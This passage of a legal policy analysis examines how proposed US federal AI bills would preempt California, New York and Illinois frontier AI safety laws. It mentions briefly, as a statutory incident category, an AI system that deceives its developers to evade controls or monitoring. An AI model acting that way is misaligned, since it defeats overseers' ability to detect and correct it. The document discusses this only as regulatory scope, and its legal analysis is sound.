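Bullock considers this the draft's greatest strength. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for those auditors, so they may compete for customers by being lenient. California requires developers to publish a safety plan, but xAI complies with a very brief one. Federal rules could set minimum standards for both the auditors and the plans.

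The draft is weaker on what happens after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but Bullock doubts that it would clearly have the power to make the developer fix the problems an auditor found. The auditors would also apply an odd standard, asking whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it. A company that expects its model to cure many diseases could defend a considerable risk on that basis, unless CAISI wrote strict rules for estimating benefits.

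### Where "development" ends

In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would leave in force generally applicable laws and laws on "post-deployment activities", including how companies distribute, offer and use AI.

The draft defines "development" as the acts a developer performs or directs before the model is deployed. The definition lists setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to deploy. The draft defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or assessing it.

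Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until March, lets outside testers examine it in April and sells access from May. Under the draft, development ends in May, because giving testers the model only to assess it doesn't count as deployment. A state law on the company's earlier internal use would probably be preempted, since that use comes before deployment. The state could reply that the draft exempts laws on the "use" of AI from preemption, but it exempts them as laws on post-deployment activities.

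The draft's preemption is wider than its federal duties for two reasons. The duties apply only to frontier models, while the ban on state laws covers "any" AI model, a term defined broadly enough to include a small program trained to rank job applicants. A state could not specifically regulate that program's development, even though no federal safety duty would apply to it. The definition of "deploy" also refers only to frontier models, so courts would have to decide when development ends for other models.

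The word "specifically" is the hardest to interpret. Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses it. He thinks it is narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates" in the 2003 spam law, which preempts a state law only if that law's text names the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* when it held that California couldn't escape a federal ban on state slaughterhouse rules by regulating the sale of the meat instead.

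Suppose a state bans companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, it has to change only its finished product, so the law probably survives preemption. If the company would have to retrain the model to comply, it could argue that the state is really regulating development. Bullock places Idaho's 2026 chatbot law among these uncertain cases.

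Bullock is more confident, perhaps too confident, that the clause would preempt Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. Colorado's requirement that developers inform their customers about a tool looks at least as much like a rule on distribution as a rule on development, and the draft exempts rules on distribution from preemption. Bullock also acknowledges that the cases he relies on involved broader preemption clauses. A judge could reasonably read "specifically" to require that the state aimed its law at development.

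A longer list of laws exempt from preemption would have prevented some of these disputes. Bullock suggests amending the draft so that states would lose only the kinds of rules that the federal government was adopting. He thinks most of the AI safety community would then support the draft or stay neutral.

### Arguments over the trade

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors argued that someone would govern AI in any case, so the choice was whether the country would have a clear national framework. Both had compromised: Obernolte accepted audits and incident reports, and Trahan accepted a limit on state laws despite opposition from most of her party.

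Bullock called the result the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but "net-negative as written". His main concern was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects the dangers of AI to become more obvious as models improve, so states could pass laws that had no chance in 2026. States have also passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a federal framework that was adequate in 2026 might stay in place long after it became inadequate.

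That judgement depends on a guess about how much stronger the states' next laws would be. If they were only slightly stronger, going three years without them would be a small sacrifice for a working federal regulator, which might take years to build after an emergency. The sunset should also limit the damage, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. California, for instance, could presumably enforce its frontier law again when the three years ended. But Congress could make the preemption permanent, as it did with the Internet Tax Freedom Act's moratorium.

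Safety groups thought the federal duties were too little in return for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which ArcaMax reprinted, quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft fails that test because it preempts state laws on "any" model but sets duties only for frontier models. Steinhauser also praised its focus on catastrophic risk and the involvement of both parties.

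Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected to the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The title exaggerates, since the draft would have left most consumer law unchanged. The draft also offered workers some protection by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Some industry groups opposed the draft as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

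House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*, Ted Lieu said the draft would not work because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", and promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year. Bullock thought some of this criticism was misguided because nobody had yet introduced a more ambitious federal framework for frontier safety.

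### The FRONTIER Act of July

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the parts of the June draft on frontier models and rewrites the preemption clause.

Section 9 of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. It would exempt generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, a state's rules for its own use of AI, and laws protecting minors. This is close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock wanted.

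The new clause had no end date, so states would have lost fewer powers but might never have got them back. The word "new" in the clause was also ambiguous, because a state could argue that it meant obligations created after the federal law, which would leave the existing frontier laws in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and the ban on "enforcing" state laws fits that reading, but courts don't have to follow a sponsor's summary.

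Section 9 also did not delay preemption until the federal duties began. Large developers would have had a year from enactment to publish their safety plans, so for up to a year they might have had no state or federal duty to publish one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports outside audits of AI companies, asked the sponsors to fix this.

The July bill also changed the criteria for who had which obligations. The June draft used only revenue, while the July bill also counted spending on AI development over three years.

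| Tier in the July bill | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety plan and yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The July bill's duties for large developers would cover a start-up that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion a year on AI development, but the June draft's would not have. The change makes sense because a company's spending on development is a better sign of how powerful its models might be than its earnings from them.

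States would have kept a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could have chosen to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But this power would not have let a state respond to a danger that the federal rules overlooked.

Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws and thought it would be hard to pass. Rep. Lori Trahan's office included the quotation in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill, so it is poor evidence of general opinion. But Bullock had opposed the June version, which makes his support better evidence that narrowing preemption won people over.

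### Other drafts that kept preemption

Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill in September. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of seriously harming more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's proposals "sensible policies" that it had openly advocated since June.

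Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would prevent stronger rules later. Both bills used the same numbers, but Anthropic's draft covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

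### The bills of December

By December 4, three proposals led the debate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | What it would add | Stricter state laws |
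|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its core became the July FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | Barred for three years if they specifically regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House | Licensed evaluators and emergency orders | New duties barred in three areas, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte | Independent evaluators, but no binding federal safety standards | Allowed |
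| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Federal approval before release | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability | Allowed |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. He had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Under the bill, independent organisations would evaluate models, and no advanced model could be released without approval.

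The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. The government would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

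These bills would set minimum standards, but courts might still strike down some stricter state laws. If CAISI approved a model and a state forbade its release, the developer could comply with both by staying out of that state. But it could still argue that the state was obstructing Congress's plan, as Honda successfully argued about car-safety rules in *Geier*. A clearly worded savings clause would make that argument much harder to win.

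Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". So far the shift is mostly among Democrats. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three proposals. Trahan says that talks with Obernolte continue, and an agreement may well require concessions that include preemption.

### The midterms and the president's signature

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will then decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a ban on state AI laws with no federal requirements attached has little chance of passing. Sponsors of the current bills will have to introduce them again.

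Federal AI bills still need Republican support after the election. Republicans can probably still block an ordinary bill in the Senate, and President Trump can veto one that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Trump has sought preemption since 2025 and could demand it in return for signing a safety bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

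The administration has since become more willing to impose requirements on AI developers. On June 12 it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. By early December a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Because the administration already asks for audits, the president has less reason to veto a law requiring them, but also less need for such a law.

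A safety law could reduce the president's power. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Those orders would have required written findings, expired unless the Commerce secretary renewed them, and been open to challenge in court. An export control like the one on Fable 5 would have been unenforceable if it rested substantially on such a risk, though the administration could have tried to justify it on other grounds.

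If the new Congress passes preemption, the law will more likely resemble the July bill than the 2025 ban, overriding state rules only on subjects where Congress adopts its own. The two sides may well reject each other's terms. States would then keep their present powers and could pass stricter laws in the sessions that begin in January.

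## What each clause would do to state frontier AI laws

While Congress argued over preemption, California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. ALEC's tax bill would barely affect these laws, but the 2025 moratorium would have made nearly all their provisions unenforceable. Montana's right-to-compute law and the June 2026 federal draft would have mixed effects, which often depend on how a state words a particular duty.

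### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, came first. According to the text in the law archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its thresholds are 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model, counting any later fine-tuning, and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer. The June 2026 federal draft borrowed both thresholds but added a minimum revenue for other frontier developers.

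California requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether to release a model. The law doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be, but it does require developers to follow their own frameworks.

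All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The table draws on the statutes and on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
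| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fee to cover the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ceiling on local rules | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which apply only to large developers. A smaller developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must also report incidents but doesn't face these penalties if it fails to.

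New York goes further than California in two other ways. Its office for frontier AI can write rules, including new reporting requirements, so the state can demand more information without passing another statute. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

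Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a safety group that supported the bill, worried instead that a company that promises to do four things and does them will pass, even if its model is still dangerous. Wisor's description is closer to the text, which mainly requires auditors to check compliance, although they must also assess the company's internal controls.

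California and Illinois also limit their own cities. California preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois clause covers only frontier models, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a ban on local AI regulation. Chicago could still regulate a small program that screens tenants, but its power would be less certain if a landlord screened them with a chatbot built on a frontier model.

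### How the text travelled

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but negotiated an amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law.

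The copying is easy to see in the legislative findings. California's findings begin by declaring that the state "is leading the world" in AI through its companies and universities. The amendment from the New York State Assembly (2026) declares the same of New York and keeps California's hope that AI will improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York changed this to describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, and Illinois went back to "approaches". The change could matter if a company publishes a page of general principles, because New York would have a better argument than California that this isn't enough.

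Illinois legislators tried several versions. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), an earlier House bill, kept the title of California's law and changed CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to "ILCompute". The phrase "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" appears in all three enacted laws and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill that would require child-protection plans from chatbot companies.

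Safety advocates helped spread the text of SB 53, much as ALEC spreads its own model bills. A California Legislature analysis names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, as the bill's source. Wisor then helped shape the Illinois bill. Anthropic, a developer, also contributed ideas. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a transparency framework that Anthropic published as a recommendation for state, federal and foreign legislators. SB 53 isn't strictly a model bill, because it was written for one state, but advocates have used it like one.

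### Whether the template helps or hinders stricter laws

The CSIS study found that state frontier bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions and grow more alike. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and lost it before passing. New York dropped outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk from its bill. CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because other states' bills quickly became more like it.

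The timing fits in New York, where the governor's amendment came after California's law. But industry had opposed the stricter provisions anyway, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher frontier bill, in 2024. Without California's text to fall back on, New York might have ended up with no law.

Illinois is better evidence that the template can help. About nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois combined California's framework with New York's shorter deadline, fees and higher penalties, and added the audits that both states had left out. Dougherty reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. They probably found an audit easier to accept because they already had to do most of what the auditors would check.

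Supporters of transparency laws also have a good reason to start with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so it makes sense to hold developers to their own safety commitments first. The state could then use incident reports to inform stricter rules.

So far, states have only added ways to inform the government and check on companies. None of the three laws, in California, New York and Illinois, requires approval before release, pauses training or makes developers strictly liable. Legislators could also weaken liability for developers that publish a safety plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate Senate bill, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency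 report, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The enacted Illinois law leaves all existing remedies in place, as do California's and New York's.

Similar state laws make it harder to argue for preemption by complaining of a confusing patchwork, but they also give Congress a ready-made text to adopt as a national ceiling. California and New York let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act this way, but only if the federal rule also requires audits at least as strict as its own. That condition guards against a weaker federal standard, but it would not protect the Illinois law from express preemption.

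### Seven measures against four clauses

The table applies each clause to seven measures. The measures are worded the way frontier laws usually are, and they place duties only on developers of the largest models. "T" means the result follows from the clause's text, and "R" means it depends on how courts read the clause.

The results for ALEC's tax bill and Montana's law matter mainly for agencies and cities, since a legislature can override either clause in its next bill. For the 2025 moratorium, "blocked" means the state couldn't have enforced the measure for ten years.

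| Measure | ALEC's tax bill | Montana's right to compute | 2025 parity exception | 2026 bar on development laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Allowed (T) | Probably allowed (R) | Blocked (T) | Mostly blocked (T) |
| Incident reports | Allowed (T) | Probably allowed (R) | Blocked (T) | Probably allowed for incidents after release only (R) |
| Outside audits | Allowed (T) | Probably allowed, unless a condition of using the model (R) | Blocked (T) | Mostly blocked (R) |
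| Developer fees | Probably allowed (R) | Probably allowed, unless a condition of using the model (R) | Blocked (T) | Blocked for developing a model, probably allowed for offering one (R) |
| Approval before release | Allowed (T) | Must pass the strict test (T) | Blocked (T) | Probably blocked (R) |
| Pause on training above a compute threshold | Allowed (T) | Probably fails the strict test (R) | Probably blocked (R) | Blocked (T) |
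| Strict liability | Allowed (T) | Probably allowed (R) | Blocked if only for AI (T) | Probably allowed (R) |

As written, the three frontier laws would not have qualified for the 2025 moratorium's exception for criminal provisions, because their main penalties are civil. If they had qualified, every result in the moratorium's column could have been different.

**Fees under ALEC's bill.** New York and Illinois divide the cost of running their laws among large developers. ALEC's bill restricts only taxes, and this charge looks like the regulatory fee in the Puerto Rico phone case if the agencies collect only what they spend on oversight. If a court decided it was a tax, the court would have to strike it down under the bill, because other software companies don't pay it. The statutes call the charge a "share", an "assessment" or, in Illinois, a "fee", but a court is unlikely to decide the question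 by the name.

**Conditions under Montana's law.** Duties to publish a document or report an accident don't stop anyone from using a computer, so a court would probably find that they don't restrict computer use. New York's fee rule does, because a developer that hasn't paid may not develop or operate a frontier model. If a Montana agency copied that rule, payment would be a "condition" of using computational resources, and the agency would have to justify it under the strict test. The agency could avoid this by billing developers and suing those that don't pay. It could also require an annual audit without making a good result a condition of running the model.

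An agency would have to justify requiring approval before release, whatever it called the requirement, because the law expressly lists permits. The preamble would help the agency somewhat, since in it the Montana Legislature acknowledged warnings by industry leaders that some uses of powerful computers may pose "a high risk to public health and safety". A requirement to test whether a model can help with biological weapons might pass, but a general licence for every large model would be much harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

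A pause on training would also be hard to defend as "demonstrably necessary," because a company barred from training a model in Billings could train it in Wyoming and sell it to Montanans. An approval rule for models offered in Montana wouldn't have this problem.

A developer could raise one constitutional argument even against a later frontier statute. The law's findings state that the Montana constitution's rights to property and free expression "also embody the notion" of a fundamental right to use computational resources. If a court agreed, the later statute would have to meet a demanding test, even if the legislature repealed the law containing the findings. The developer's lawyers would cite the finding, but a court is unlikely to accept it, because courts decide what a constitution means and a finding from 2025 is weak evidence of what the constitution's drafters intended.

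**A pause under the 2025 moratorium.** The moratorium applied to laws regulating AI models in interstate commerce. A state could have defended a pause on training by arguing that a model nobody has trained yet isn't in commerce. The developer would have answered that the pause regulates the model by preventing it from existing, and that renting thousands of chips from other states is plainly interstate commerce. The developer's argument is stronger, but the wording left room for dispute.

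**Incidents under the 2026 draft.** The draft would have barred states from specifically regulating a model's development, which ended at its release. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights in March, the company releases the model in May, and someone uses the stolen copy in a deadly attack in June. The theft happened during development, but the deaths happened after release. A state would argue that it only wants a report about the deaths. The developer could reply that the theft is what makes the event reportable, and that security during training is part of development.

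The frameworks are easier to classify because most of their topics concern decisions before release, such as which capabilities count as dangerous and how to secure unreleased weights. States could perhaps still have required a shorter document about responding to incidents after release. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the framework, so it would have shrunk too.

**Approval under the 2026 draft.** A court that looked at practical effects would probably find a state approval rule preempted. The draft's definition of development includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and an approval rule gives that decision to the state. The state could argue that its rule only limits the offering of a product, which the draft left states free to regulate.

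**Strict liability.** A strictly liable developer must pay for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains that the 2026 draft would not preempt "common law remedies". Courts already impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and they could extend that rule to dangerous models. A statute that made only frontier developers strictly liable is more likely to be preempted, because it isn't common law and would push developers to train their models differently. It would probably still survive preemption, since it requires no particular conduct during development and applies only once someone is hurt.

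Under the 2025 moratorium, the same statute would have been unenforceable because it is a liability rule only for AI. The older rule on dangerous activities applies to everyone, which would have helped it qualify for the parity exception. But the exception also required a law to treat non-AI systems with "comparable functions" in the same manner, and dynamite does not have functions comparable to those of a frontier model.

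### When nothing comparable exists

Parity is easy to apply to an AI program that does payroll, because ordinary payroll software does the same job. A state that requires both to keep records for five years treats them equally. Parity is harder to apply to a frontier model, which can write software, explain a medical scan, and search a company's network for weaknesses on its own. Ordinary programs do parts of this, but none does all of it.

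The effect of that gap depends on how the drafters use the comparator. Consider two possible clauses:

1. A state may not regulate AI worse than comparable non-AI systems.
2. A state may not regulate AI, unless it regulates comparable non-AI systems in the same way.

The two clauses differ in who must identify a similar system, and that side loses if none exists. Under the first, a developer that objects to a safety law must point to a similar system that the state treats better, as the railroad in the Alabama case pointed to barges. Under the second, the state must point to a comparable system to use the exception. The 2025 moratorium followed the second pattern.

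A parity clause can therefore work as a prohibition, even though it sounds like a demand for equal treatment. It would let states regulate AI that does familiar work but not AI that does something new. That is a strange result for safety policy, because existing law often doesn't cover new abilities.

Comparing frontier models with broadly similar products wouldn't necessarily help a state defend its safety law. Defenders of parity can answer that courts don't have to look for an identical product, and can point to the Maryland tax agency, which compared digital advertisements with newspaper ones because both try to persuade people. It is reasonable to expect some judges to compare frontier models just as broadly. But search engines also answer questions and word processors also help people write, and neither has to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, so the safety law would fail.

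The state would want to compare frontier AI with chemical plants or airliners, which governments regulate closely because accidents can kill many people. That comparison depends on risk, but the 2025 text based the comparison on functions and allowed only non-AI "models" and "systems" as comparators, so the state probably could not have used a chemical plant. Even a clause that allowed a broader range of comparators would save a frontier law only if it let the court compare dangers.

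### One duty in neutral terms

A second answer is that legislators can avoid preemption by regulating the danger directly, whatever technology causes it. There is also a good case for this apart from preemption, because compute is only a rough measure of danger. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A rule based on harm would cover those models too.

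California's incident-reporting duty is a fair test because the incidents it covers are already defined mostly by harm. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. A neutral version could require anyone who makes a computer system to report the following within 15 days.

| Incident, in neutral terms | Who else would have to report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to the system's code or settings without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result | Makers of hospital, factory and vehicle software |
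| The system materially contributes to a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Makers of software for aircraft, power grids and banks |
| Its maker loses control of the system, and a person dies or is hurt as a result | Makers of medical pumps, lifts and industrial robots |
| The system deceives its maker in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes such a disaster more likely | Nobody, in practice |

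The first three rows work well. A court wouldn't have to choose a comparator, because every computer system it might choose would be under the same duty. The neutral version would also have a much better chance under the 2026 draft, which left generally applicable laws in force. A state could therefore probably require reports of accidents that happen before release. Under the 2025 moratorium, one obstacle would have remained. If courts had read its conditions as cumulative, the law would also have needed the primary purpose of helping people deploy AI, and no incident-reporting law has that purpose.

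SB 53 applies to a small number of companies, while the neutral version applies to every software maker in the state, including thousands whose products could never cause a catastrophe. Many software makers would already report the same accidents to another regulator. The legislature could exempt them, but if it exempted enough industries, only AI developers would be left and a court might stop treating the law as general.

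Restoring the compute threshold in neutral terms wouldn't help much. The state could limit the duty to systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to produce, without mentioning AI. But a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific machines, would have to run continuously for about three years to reach that number. Almost nothing except AI training would meet the threshold, and a judge who considered the law's practical effect would notice this.

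The fourth row is the real failure because ordinary software can malfunction or hide a virus, but it doesn't deceive its developers to escape their monitoring. The neutral wording changes little, since only AI developers would ever have to file such a report.

It is also the only one of the four incidents that a developer must report before anyone is hurt. The neutral version would therefore keep the reports made after a disaster but might lose the one that could help prevent it. Safety frameworks raise the same problem, because a duty to publish one becomes less neutral the more closely it fits the risks of frontier models. A state could require a published plan from anyone whose activity might kill more than 50 people, which would also cover dams and chemical plants. But a useful plan for a frontier model has to address matters such as stolen weights and dangerous capabilities that appear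 during training.

Legislators who want parity without this result could change the clause instead of the safety law. They could tell courts to compare systems that pose similar risks, and add that a rule isn't discriminatory merely because no comparable system exists. Developers could then no longer defeat a safety rule just by showing that their model is the first of its kind, but they could still challenge a law that burdened AI bookkeeping software and exempted competing products that don't use AI.
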